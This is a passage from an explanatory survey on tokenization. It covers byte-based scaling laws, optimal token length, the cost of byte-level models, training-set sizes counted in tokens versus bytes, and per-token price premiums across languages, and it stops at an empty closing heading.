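For the latent models, b was 0.479, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.458 to 0.500. Doubling the bytes per token therefore calls for 39% more text and a 44% larger model. The exponent for compute, a, was 0.475. If it were 0.5, bytes per parameter would not change with the compute budget. The conventional tokenizers gave similar exponents, 0.446 for b and 0.501 for a.

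At 10²⁰ FLOP, the best ratio was 62 bytes per parameter for the latent models, 59 for the conventional ones, and 60 for models that cut text into segments of equal length. The table compares a rule of 60 bytes per parameter with the older rule at that budget, using C = 6ND and leaving out the embedding tables.

| Budget of 10²⁰ FLOP | Llama 3's BPE, 4.57 bytes per token | SuperBPE, 6.16 bytes per token |
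|---|---|---|
| **20 tokens per parameter** | | |
| Parameters | 0.91 billion | 0.91 billion |
| Text | 83 GB | 112 GB |
| **60 bytes per parameter** | | |
| Parameters | 1.13 billion | 1.31 billion |
| Text | 68 GB | 78 GB |
| Tokens | 14.8 billion | 12.7 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 13.1 | 9.7 |

A model that reads single bytes would need 60 tokens per parameter under the same rule.

Limisiewicz and colleagues present their result as a generalisation of Hoffmann's, but their ratio of 60 bytes per parameter is lower. At 4.57 bytes per token, Hoffmann's 20 tokens per parameter is 91 bytes, about 50% more. The two ratios would agree only for a tokenizer with 3 bytes per token. Counting embedding parameters widens the gap. One BPE model in the study has 966 million counted parameters and another 279 million in its embeddings, and including these lowers its ratio from 13 tokens per parameter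 to about 10. The two studies also differ in training text, model design and fitting methods, any of which could change the ratio. The evidence that bytes are the better unit is therefore stronger than the evidence that 60 is the right number.

The ratio of bytes to parameters is also only approximately constant. With a at 0.475, it falls by about a quarter between the smallest and largest budgets in the study. If that continued, the optimal ratio at 10²⁶ FLOP would be half its value at 10²⁰. In the fit for conventional tokenizers, the ratio barely declines with compute, but it falls by about 18% between single characters and SuperBPE. Limisiewicz and colleagues expect the ratio to hold at larger scales because it looked steadiest above 10²⁰ FLOP, where the central model does most of the computation.

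*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best byte-level models had about 3.2 times as many bytes of text per parameter as models with an ordinary tokenizer. This appears to contradict a ratio shared by different tokenizers, but only the byte models had two extra training methods, one of which shows the model 1.9 times as much text for the same compute. When Wang and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models without either method, the optimum at 10¹⁹ FLOP was about 52 bytes per parameter for byte models and 42 for the others. At 10²⁰ FLOP, it was 38 and 39. These results support a shared ratio, though in these fits it declines as compute grows.

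### The best token length changes with scale

The first law shows how to divide a budget once the tokenizer is chosen. Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted a second law to find the best bytes per token, with L\* as the lowest loss for a given budget and T:

L\* = L₀ × C^γ + F × log²(C^δ × T / T₀) + E

The first term falls as compute grows, because γ is negative. The squared logarithm is zero at T = T₀ / C^δ and rises on both sides, so tokens can be too short or too long. For the latent models, the best length was 3.69 bytes at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.33 at 2 × 10²¹. The conventional tokenizers show the same trend in their lowest measured losses, in bits per byte:

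| Budget (FLOP) | Characters (1.01) | 90% disabled (3.71) | 75% disabled (4.16) | Full BPE (4.57) | SuperBPE (6.16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.2678 | 1.0819 | 1.0709 | **1.0635** | 1.0682 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.0519 | 0.9554 | 0.9502 | **0.9461** | 0.9532 |
| 10²¹ | 0.9253 | 0.8665 | **0.8658** | 0.8659 | 0.8763 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.9027 | **0.8466** | 0.8469 | 0.8479 | 0.8582 |

At the largest budget, the vocabulary with 90% of its entries disabled did best. Its lead over the full vocabulary is only 0.0013 bits per byte, so Limisiewicz and colleagues base their claim on the fitted trend instead. They suggest that shorter tokens help because the model processes the same passage in more steps and therefore with more computation.

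Schaeffer and Koyejo dispute that bits per byte compares tokenizers fairly. Their objection applies to the table above, where the tokenizers produce different units. It does not affect the first law, which compares models with the same value of T, or the latent models, which all predict single bytes whatever their segment length.

For conventional tokenizers, the fitted constants give a best token length of about 2.8 bytes at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, although the study tested no lengths between 1.01 and 3.71 bytes. The same constants give a length below one byte at around 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is impossible for text, so the decline has to slow before then. Limisiewicz and colleagues tested their formula for latent models by fitting it to results at budgets up to 10²¹ FLOP and predicting the losses at 2 × 10²¹. It predicted them better than a formula with a fixed best length, but the test covers only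 a doubling of compute.

These results point the opposite way from Tao's. Limisiewicz and colleagues offer three reasons:

- **Embeddings:** In Tao's experiments, a small model with a small vocabulary saved compute that it could spend on longer training. That favoured short tokens at small scale and made longer ones look better as models grew.
- **Range:** BPE vocabularies reach only a narrow range of token lengths, most of it on the side of the curve where longer tokens still help.
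- **Test passages:** Tao's team gave every model the same number of tokens of context, so tokenizers with longer tokens got longer passages. The later bytes of a passage are easier to predict, which lowers the average loss.

Embeddings take up a much larger share of the parameters in small models than in large ones. They make up 82 million of the 107 million parameters in the smallest BPE model that Limisiewicz and colleagues trained, and 524 million of the 7 billion in the largest. Comparing vocabularies in small models therefore largely means comparing how many parameters each one uses for embeddings, and the results may not hold for large models.

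Meister also found that the ranking of tokenizers changes with model size. Between the smallest and largest of four sizes, about 12% of tokenizer pairs switched places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.765 by Kendall's tau. Small runs can therefore rule out poor tokenizers, but they can't reliably separate two good ones. Longer training had less effect. When Meister trained five of the models on a further 10 billion tokens, roughly doubling their training, their ranking by bits per byte didn't change.

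With shorter tokens, a model of a given size needs more compute to process the same text, so a developer who expects heavy use might accept a slightly worse loss in exchange for longer tokens. Limisiewicz and colleagues compared two latent models that each needed about 2.1 billion FLOP per byte to run. The smaller had 3.3 billion parameters and 4-byte segments, and the larger had 6.7 billion parameters and 8-byte segments. The smaller model scored 70.6% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, compared with 68.6% for the larger. Shorter segments did about as well as longer ones on a set of easy science questions and better on a harder set.

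### Other languages

The figure of 60 bytes applies to English. A language's byte premium is the number of bytes a text takes in that language divided by the number the same content takes in English. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained separate latent models for six languages at 10²⁰ FLOP, and added a control with a dummy byte inserted after each byte of English.

| Language | Byte premium | Best bytes per parameter | Best bytes per token |
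|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 62.1 | 3.71 |
| French | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.16 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 61.2 | 5.11 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 75.8 | 4.58 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 96.3 | 5.67 |
| English with dummy bytes | 2.0 | 91.1 | 6.97 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 95.5 | 8.09 |

The most informative row is the control, where the best ratio was 91. It would have stayed at 62 if only the number of bytes mattered, and doubled to 124 if only the content mattered. Bytes are a better unit than tokens for moving a training plan from one tokenizer to another within English, but measuring in bytes doesn't remove differences between languages.

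Models trained on all six languages together gave more uniform ratios, between 69 and 78 bytes per parameter. The best token length still rose with the byte premium, from 3.4 bytes for English to 6.3 for Hindi. A shared BPE tokenizer can't easily match these lengths, because its token lengths follow each language's share of its training text. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the tokenizers of Llama 3, Qwen3 and EuroLLM, a European multilingual model, produce tokens that are longer than optimal in English and Arabic and shorter than optimal in Vietnamese and Hindi.

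All of these language results come from a single budget. The study as a whole is also limited by using the same learning rate at every scale, and it didn't test other rules for splitting text before merging, or vocabularies built by methods unrelated to BPE. It covers only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, use only some of theirs, and their best ratio may be different.

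### The cost of reading single bytes

In *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared the compute that byte-level and tokenized models need to reach the same loss. They trained models of 48 million to 1.2 billion parameters at matched budgets, some on raw bytes and some with Llama 2's tokenizer.

| Target loss | With Llama 2's tokenizer | With raw bytes | Ratio |
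|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 bits per byte | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 7.9 |
| 0.8 bits per byte | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.3 |

They extrapolate that the two kinds of model would perform equally well at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, six times the largest budget they used. The table's last figure for raw bytes is also slightly beyond that budget. The character-level models of Limisiewicz and colleagues also did much worse than full BPE. At 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, they had a higher loss than full BPE had reached with a quarter of the compute.

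The gap probably narrows because large byte models learn some of what a tokenizer supplies. Lee and colleagues found that their models were most uncertain at the bytes where Llama 2's tokenizer would start a new token, and fairly sure of the bytes that followed. Learning this depends on reading from left to right. Diffusion models, which fill in missing text in any order, needed 34 times as much compute with bytes as with tokens to reach 1.2 bits per byte, and the projected crossover was at 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

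The result also depends on whether the comparison holds model size or compute equal. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, byte models had a lower loss than conventional models with the same number of parameters, but a higher loss at the same compute. A byte model takes about four times as many steps through the same text, so at equal size it uses far more compute. When Wang and colleagues made conventional models pass each text through their layers four times, most of the byte models' advantage disappeared.

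### Which comparisons need the tokenizer stated

Within one family of models, findings about how model size and data should grow together don't need converting from tokens to bytes. If the tokenizer and the mix of text stay the same, changing the unit alters the constants but not the exponents. Hoffmann's conclusion that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion is one such finding, and Limisiewicz and colleagues reached nearly the same result with other tokenizers.

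Estimates of training compute from 6ND, including those that regulators use, also remain valid as long as D is in native tokens. The formula is based on the number of steps a model takes, so converting D to a reference tokenizer would introduce an error. It is less accurate for very short tokens because it omits the compute used to relate tokens to one another, which grows with sequence length. 6ND leaves out about 5% of the compute for Wang and colleagues' conventional model with a billion parameters and about 17% for the byte model, according to their more detailed formula.

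Tokens per parameter can't be compared across model families without knowing the bytes per token, the language mix and which parameters the developer counted. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on English text with SuperBPE is trained on 35% more text per parameter than one that uses Llama 3's tokenizer. The same problem affects predicted per-token losses and E, the supposed minimum loss for any model.

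Claims about the best vocabulary size or token length need the most context because they depend on the training budget, the language, the size of the embedding table and whether the test passages were equally long in tokens or in bytes. Tao and Limisiewicz made these choices differently and reached opposite conclusions, so a developer cannot rely on either result to choose a vocabulary size.

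## Training-set sizes reported in tokens, 2022 to 2026

A rule stated in tokens per parameter gives developers a practical reason to count training text in tokens. Around 2022, bytes were still common, especially for multilingual models. *A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) names XLM-R, BLOOM and XGLM as models whose developers reported data in bytes. By 2024, developers usually reported tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) lists 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 and 12 trillion for Databricks' DBRX, and estimates that training sets grew 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024.

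In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) released a collection of English web text and reported its size as 15 trillion tokens. They said this was enough to train a compute-optimal model with more than 500 billion parameters, an estimate that is easy to make from a token count. They also noted that the developers of Llama 3 and Mixtral published neither the training data nor much about how they made it. For many models, outsiders know little about the training data beyond the total number of tokens.

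### What the total includes

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, separates three quantities that such a total could refer to. The measured supply is the number of tokens in the sources after cleaning. The unique tokens are those in the final training set, with each document counted once. The training exposure is the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats. A model that makes four passes over a trillion unique tokens has an exposure of four trillion, and a developer could report either number. Estimates of training compute require the exposure figure. Our World in Data (2026), by contrast, counts each item once in its series on dataset sizes, however often it is repeated in training.

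Even "unique" depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for duplicates. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares five web datasets before and after a search for near-copies across the whole collection (in trillions of tokens):

| Dataset | Total | Unique | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| FineWebEdu-2 | 5.4 | 1.1 | – |
| DCLM | 3.8 | 1.0 | – |
| FineWebEdu | 1.3 | 0.2 | – |
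| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

FineWebEdu has more total tokens than Nemotron-CC-HQ but only a third as many unique tokens. Language models wrote 30% of Nemotron-CC. According to *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), such text is appealing because repeating human text typically brings little further gain after about four passes. The paper also warns that models trained on unconstrained synthetic text can lose the rarer patterns of human writing.

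Images and sound have no natural size in text tokens. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that an image holds at least as much information as three text tokens, while image encoders often use hundreds. They use 30, which puts ten years of the world's photographs at 300 trillion tokens. The total would be 30 trillion at 3 tokens per image and 3,000 trillion at 300. They also count a second of video as 30 tokens, although its speech amounts to no more than four or five.

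### Four figures converted to bytes

FineWeb's count uses the tokenizer of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Penedo and colleagues had 36 trillion GPT-2 tokens after basic filtering and 15 trillion after further filtering and deduplication. The dataset has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).

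On English web pages, Villalobos and colleagues measured 4.2 characters (so about 4.2 bytes) per token for GPT-2's tokenizer and 4.41 for cl100k, the GPT-4 tokenizer that DBRX also uses. For Llama 3's tokenizer, Limisiewicz and colleagues give 4.57 bytes per token. Multiplying tokens by bytes per token gives the amount of text:

| Training set | Reported tokens | Bytes per token | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
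| FineWeb, 2026 | 18.5 trillion | 4.2 | 77.7 TB |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 15 trillion | 4.57 | 68.6 TB |
| FineWeb, 2024 | 15 trillion | 4.2 | 63.0 TB |
| DBRX, 2024 | 12 trillion | 4.41 | 52.9 TB |

Converting tokens to bytes leaves the datasets in the same order, but Llama 3's training set and the 2024 FineWeb, which have the same number of tokens, differ by 9% in bytes. Some of that gap may come from the sample texts, since Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer on GPT-4's. At 4.41 bytes per token for Llama 3, the gap would be 5%. The table also uses English-prose ratios for all the data, although Llama 3 and DBRX were trained on code too. Code usually has shorter tokens. For example, StarCoderData contains 882 gigabytes of code and related text in about 250 billion tokens, or 3.5 bytes per token.

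A dataset with fewer tokens can contain more text only if its tokens are longer by a greater percentage than the gap in token counts. The tokenizers in Chiu's English test differed by at most 21%, so for English text and ordinary tokenizers, it is fairly safe to assume that a dataset that leads by more than about a fifth in tokens also contains more text. DBRX would have needed tokens 25% longer than FineWeb's to contain as much text.

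When two training sets are close in size, which one is larger can depend on the number of bytes per token. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists two open collections, the Common Pile at 8 terabytes of text and Common Corpus at 2 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes per token, they are the same size. At 3.5, Common Corpus would be smaller, at 7 terabytes, and at 4.5 it would be larger, at 9. An average for English text can't settle which is larger because Common Corpus is multilingual. But its developers published a tokenizer with 65,536 entries, and *Common Corpus* (2025) reports that only Gemma 3's tokenizer, with four times as many entries, needed fewer tokens per word across six languages.

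*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by giving the size of FineWeb's multilingual successor as 20 terabytes and 5 billion documents, with no token count. It also lists words, documents and disk size for the 80 largest languages. But *EngGPT2* (2026), on an Italian model that used part of the collection, puts FineWeb2 at "roughly 3 trillion tokens". The word counts in the FineWeb2 list add up to 3.3 trillion, so this figure is probably a word count mistaken for a token count. At 4 bytes per token, 20 terabytes would be 5 trillion tokens.

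### Why equal bytes are not equal content

Bytes remove the tokenizer from the count but not the writing system. Arnett and colleagues introduced the byte premium to correct for this. It has two parts:

byte premium = (bytes per character, relative to English) × (characters needed for the same content, relative to English)

Bytes per character and characters per text can have opposite effects on a text's size in bytes. Chinese characters take three bytes each, but a Chinese text needs far fewer characters than its English translation. Burmese characters also take three bytes each, but Burmese text is not comparably shorter.

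To measure the premium, Arnett and colleagues took up to 100,000 translated passages for each of 2,656 language pairs and averaged the ratio of bytes. They then fitted one number per language, so dividing one language's number by another's gives the premium between them. Adding the Bible and a smaller set of translations brought the coverage to 1,155 languages. Results from the three sources had correlations above 0.9.

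Dividing FineWeb2's disk sizes by these premiums gives the amount of English text with about the same content:

| Language | Byte premium | Size in FineWeb2 | English equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 1.82 | 5,820 GB | 3,193 GB |
| Japanese | 1.32 | 1,500 GB | 1,135 GB |
| Spanish | 1.08 | 1,320 GB | 1,218 GB |
| Hindi | 2.37 | 121 GB | 51 GB |
| Slovak | 1.04 | 85 GB | 82 GB |
| Burmese | 5.10 | 12.4 GB | 2.4 GB |
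| Icelandic | 1.15 | 10.3 GB | 8.9 GB |

Hindi has 42% more bytes than Slovak but much less content, and Burmese drops from slightly ahead of Icelandic to about a quarter of its size. Spanish also overtakes Japanese, but its 7% lead is less certain. Limisiewicz and colleagues used premiums for Russian and Hindi that are about 10% higher than these, and an error of that size could erase the lead. Some individual premiums also look doubtful. Asturian's is 1.75, although the language is closely related to Spanish and uses the same alphabet, which suggests that some of the translated passages don't match.

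It is also uncertain how well the adjusted sizes reflect what a model learns. Arnett and colleagues tested this on ten multilingual models, using benchmark scores in 22 languages. Each language's share of the training data predicted scores somewhat better after the adjustment, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Compressing the text with gzip also removes much of the extra length, reducing a premium of 4.0 to about 1.7.

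### How much text is left

The best-known estimate of the remaining supply of training text is also in tokens. In the June 2024 revision of their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues put the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. They expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

The calculation starts from the web pages in Google's index:

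250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for the uncertainty in each factor, Villalobos and colleagues estimate a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They assume that developers can use 10 to 40% of this text without losing much performance, and that training on the usable part repeatedly is equivalent to having three to five times as much of it.

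The figure of 4 bytes per token depends on the tokenizer. *The Life of a Token* (2026) uses the same figure, which makes a petabyte of text 250 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues argue that common tokenizers give similar counts. Their measurements support this for English books, where the three tokenizers they compared differ by 13%, but the same three differ by 31% on code and 53% on modern Chinese poetry.

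This hardly affects the forecast date for running out of text. Switching to another tokenizer for both the stock and the training sets would change both numbers in about the same proportion. The date moves only if there is a mismatch between the two, and if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, a 20% mismatch shifts it by two and a half months. By comparison, the uncertainty interval for the size of the web covers more than three years of growth.

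A world total is much less useful for judging how much text is available in a particular language. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national training datasets by 2028. The Hindi text in FineWeb2 holds about as much content as 51 gigabytes of English text, and the 2024 FineWeb holds roughly 1,200 times as much. Text in the smallest languages also has little variety. In 70% of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

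### Quality and repetition compared with the tokenizer

Villalobos and colleagues concede that the literal number of tokens may not be what improves a model, since quality and repetition also matter. For English datasets, the evidence supports a stronger claim, that quality and repetition matter enough to make differences between tokenizers a detail.

Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates from the same 36 trillion tokens in two ways. Comparing all 96 web snapshots with one another left 4 trillion tokens, while removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion. When they trained models on 350 billion tokens from each collection, the larger collection gave better results. The stricter method had removed good text. For one 2013 snapshot, a model trained on the 31 billion tokens this method kept did worse than one trained on 171 billion tokens drawn from what it removed.

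Selecting for quality had a similarly large effect. A small model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of educational pages, scored 33.6% on the MMLU test after 38 billion tokens. The same kind of model needed 300 billion tokens of Matrix, another web dataset, to reach that score. All these models used GPT-2's tokenizer, so differences in counting can't explain the results. Changing the tokenizer usually changes the token count of English text by 5 to 20%, far less than the fivefold difference in size and the eightfold difference in training text.

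Repeating documents inflates a training set's token count, but it can also improve the models trained on it. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates and then repeated some documents up to ten times, choosing those whose original number of copies was associated with better quality. This generally improved the models.

The argument is weaker across languages. Burmese text takes five times as many bytes as English for the same content, which is as large as the difference between the two ways of removing duplicates. The argument also fails for datasets of nearly equal size. FineWebEdu-2 is 42% larger than DCLM by total tokens but only 10% larger by unique tokens. If their developers used different tokenizers, that could reverse the order.

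## Per-token charges across languages, 2023 to 2026

When companies began to sell access to their models by the token, the same request became more expensive in languages that need more tokens. At a fixed price per token, a request that needs three times as many tokens as it would in English costs three times as much. Two papers from 2023 measured the gap between languages for the tokenizer that ChatGPT used at the time.

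### The first measurements

In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) ran 17 tokenizers on FLORES-200, a collection of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences that people had translated into 200 languages. They calculated each language's token premium by dividing its token count by the count for the same sentences in English.

With the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared, the premium was about 1.5 for Portuguese, 3 for Standard Arabic, 11.7 for Burmese and 15 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. Later papers often quote the fifteenfold figure as the maximum, but with GPT-2's tokenizer the premium for Shan was almost 19. Tokenizers designed for many languages reduced the premiums but did not eliminate them. With XLM-R's tokenizer, the premium was below 1.2 for Arabic and Bulgarian but 4.4 for Shan.

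In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested 22 languages on OpenAI's API, the paid service through which other programs use its models. The tasks included summarising news, checking claims and answering questions. Languages with their own scripts, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many tokens as English. In the summarisation test, prompts and answers in Telugu and Amharic cost up to four times as much as in English. The languages that cost more and gave worse results were often spoken by people who could least afford the service.

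### Why some languages need more tokens

Byte-pair encoding gives frequent strings their own tokens, so a tokenizer trained mostly on English breaks words in other languages into more pieces. "Have a great day!" is five tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer. The Portuguese "Tenha um ótimo dia!" is eight, and the Italian "Vi auguro una buona giornata!" is nine.

The writing system also affects token counts. The Shan word for "you" is a consonant with three marks, and each of these four characters takes three bytes. GPT-4's tokenizer has few entries for these bytes, so it splits the word into nine tokens, while the English "you" is one. Latin script helps but doesn't guarantee a low count. Yoruba, for example, uses Latin letters with tone marks and dots below, and these combinations are rare in English-dominated text.

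Some of the premium comes from the language itself. In the news translations that *The Invisible Language Tax* used, the French text had 18% more characters than the English. GPT-4o's tokenizer also needed 15% more tokens per character, so the French text took 1.36 times as many tokens. Languages that build words from stems and endings need still more tokens, because each word has many forms and few of them are frequent enough for their own entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Somide cites a 2026 study by Ovcharov of 25 European languages, which found about 1.2 tokens per word in English and 3.1 in Greek and Maltese.

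To separate these causes, Ahia and colleagues trained BPE tokenizers with vocabularies of 5,000 to 50,000 entries on the same content in languages with different scripts. Token counts differed between scripts even with the largest vocabulary. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reached a similar result with about 7,000 tokenizers, each trained on one of 97 languages. Giving every language the same amount of training text would therefore reduce premiums but not remove them.

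### What newer tokenizers changed

With GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI expanded its tokenizer's vocabulary from about 100,000 entries to about 200,000. Two studies from late 2026 compare the old tokenizer with the new one. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counts tokens in the FLORES sentences for 25 combinations of Indian language and script. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) uses 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Arimbur's team has built a competing tokenizer and Câmara runs a company that develops language models, but both studies used public tokenizers and texts, so others can check the counts.

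| Language | Text | Premium with GPT-4's tokenizer | Premium with GPT-4o's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Declaration | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| Chinese (simplified) | Declaration | 1.70 | 1.13 |
| Mizo | FLORES | 1.96 | 1.81 |
| Yoruba | Declaration | 4.63 | 3.14 |
| Hindi | FLORES | 4.78 | 1.57 |
| Tamil | FLORES | 7.63 | 1.98 |
| Amharic | Declaration | 9.99 | 6.76 |
| Odia | FLORES | 12.48 | 5.01 |
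| Santali | FLORES | 12.76 | 13.72 |

The median premium for the 25 Indian combinations fell from 4.98 to 1.82. It fell mainly for languages with a lot of text online. Odia still needs almost three times as many tokens as Bengali, and the premium for Santali, in its own Ol Chiki script, rose. These figures still apply to OpenAI's customers because its later models have kept the GPT-4o tokenizer.

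The change also removed a common way to avoid the premium. Many people in India type Hindi in Latin letters. With GPT-4's tokenizer, this took 60% fewer tokens than the same text in Devanagari, the usual script, but it takes 8% more with GPT-4o's.

In some languages, token counts now differ more between developers' tokenizers than between OpenAI's old and new ones. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 tokenizers on 1,012 FLORES sentences in 18 languages. Tamil needed 7.65 times as many tokens as English with Llama 3's vocabulary and 1.47 times as many with Gemma 3's. Malay, which uses Latin script, needed only 1.22 to 1.62 times as many as English, depending on the tokenizer. The highest count for the English sentences was 1.22 times the lowest, while for Tamil and Khmer it was more than five times the lowest.

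Vocabulary size is only part of the reason. Gemma 3 has about twice as many entries as Llama 3, but Mistral Nemo has almost the same number as Llama 3 and a Tamil premium of just 2.18. How a developer divides the entries among languages can matter more than their number. The Indian company Sarvam AI divided them more evenly than most developers do in its 30B and 105B models, whose premiums are between 1.21 and 2.50 for all 25 Indian combinations.

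Premiums also remain for European languages with plenty of text. *The Invisible Language Tax* measured seven tokenizers of widely used 2026 models, including Claude's, and found premiums of 1.31 to 1.58 for French. Across 124 translations of the same news, the median premium ranged from 1.69 to 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. Breton and Corsican took about twice as many tokens as English, though these figures come from a single document.

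### How the comparison affects the premium

A language's premium is its token count divided by the same tokenizer's English count, so a tokenizer that handles English poorly looks fairer than it is. Sarvam-1, an earlier and smaller Sarvam model, has a premium of only 1.07 for Marathi, but it needs 17% more tokens than GPT-4o for the English sentences. Dividing its Marathi count by GPT-4o's English count gives 1.25.

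The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Claude's current tokenizer has a French premium of 1.45, lower than Llama 3's 1.58 and not far above the 1.31 of Mistral's Tekken. Yet it split the French news text into about 122,000 tokens, while Tekken produced 71,000. Claude's premium looks moderate because its English count is high too. The premium compares two languages under one provider's tokenizer, so a customer choosing between providers needs the actual token counts and prices.

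The parallel text matters as well. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 short pieces of programming instruction. Their results can be set beside the other two texts, all with GPT-4o's tokenizer:

| Language | FLORES | Declaration of Human Rights | Programming lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.57 | 1.53 | 1.72 |
| Bengali | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.56 |
| Tamil | 1.98 | 2.31 | 2.09 |
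| Yoruba | – | 3.14 | 2.37 |

The lessons keep error names and code in English, which lowers the premium. Among the longer Bengali lessons, the premium is 1.50 overall and 1.79 for those written mostly in Bengali script. Roy and colleagues also average the ratios of individual pieces, so a three-word error message counts as much as a full explanation. The choice of translation has a smaller effect. Câmara compared two Portuguese versions of the Declaration and got premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 with the same tokenizer.

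Efficiency rankings are steadier than exact values. In Ovcharov's study, they hardly changed between kinds of text, with correlations above 0.97. A few published figures still need caution. For GPT-4's tokenizer, Câmara reports a Vietnamese premium of 4.45, while Petrov and colleagues report 2.45. Differences in wording can hardly explain so large a gap. One possible cause is that the two studies' text files store accented letters differently.

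#### Languages written without spaces

Many studies report tokens per word because this doesn't require translated text. The measure works badly for Japanese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces counts a whole phrase or sentence as one word. Chiu found that GPT-2's tokenizer produces 56 times as many tokens per "word" in Japanese as in English. When Petrov and colleagues compared the same content in both languages, they found that Japanese took three times as many tokens.

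Tokens per character also exaggerates the difference. The Japanese FLORES sentences have only 44% as many characters as the English ones, so a premium of 3 corresponds to nearly seven times as many tokens per character. Tokens per word can mislead even in languages that put spaces between words, because a language with long words may need fewer words to say the same thing.

#### Does Chinese save tokens?

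Writing to a model in Chinese does not necessarily save tokens, although a popular claim holds that it does because each character carries so much meaning. The Chinese FLORES sentences have only about a third as many characters as the English ones, but they are just 7% shorter in bytes, and the token count depends on how many common Chinese words have their own entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary.

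*The Invisible Language Tax* cites a 2026 study that rejects any inherent advantage for Chinese, and the paper's own counts support this. Only DeepSeek's tokenizer used fewer tokens for Chinese than for English, with a premium of 0.95. Alibaba's Qwen3 was close to equal at 1.03, GPT-4o's tokenizer was at 1.26, and Tekken was highest at 1.40. On the Declaration, DeepSeek's premium was 0.84 and Qwen2.5's was 0.90. Some Chinese tokenizers therefore give a modest saving, but most other tokenizers give none. Chinese took fewer tokens than French with six of the seven tokenizers.

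### Price, speed and space

Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly bill for an imaginary customer-service bot that handles 100,000 chats, each with 800 tokens of input and 400 of output when held in English. At GPT-4o's list prices in November 2026, the bot would cost 56,640 rupees in English, 102,829 in Marathi and 283,601 in Odia. The estimate assumes all the text is in the customer's language. Real bots usually include fixed instructions, and the gap would shrink if these were in English.

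The choice of model makes an even larger difference. On Sarvam 105B, the Odia bot would cost about 5,100 rupees, less than a tenth of the English bill on GPT-4o. Quality may differ, and Arimbur and colleagues didn't measure it.

Price thresholds can make the cost difference between languages larger than the token premium. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro up to 200,000 tokens and $4 above that. *The Invisible Language Tax* simulated a program that resends the whole conversation and adds the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens at each turn. With a premium of 1.41, the French version passes the threshold at turn 29 and the English version at turn 41. Between those turns, French costs 2.8 times as much as English.

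Longer token sequences also take longer to process. Doubling the number of tokens in the training text normally about doubles the computation, because developers cut the text into sequences of fixed length and so train on about twice as many sequences. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost and time of training, which is too high as a general rule. Quadrupling applies only to attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others, and only if every sequence becomes twice as long. The rest of the computation doubles in that case.

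Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, as it processed the FLORES sentences, and found that the time grew linearly with the number of tokens. Shan had nearly 19 times as many tokens as English but took only almost twice as long, which suggests that fixed overhead dominated for such short texts. But models usually generate text one token at a time, so the wait for a long answer grows roughly in proportion to its number of tokens.

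A premium also reduces how much content fits in the context window, the most tokens a model can take into account at once. Roy and colleagues calculate that a 128,000-token window holds as much content in Bengali as 82,000 tokens hold in English. For Yoruba, the English equivalent is 54,000 tokens.

### Does a higher token count make answers worse?

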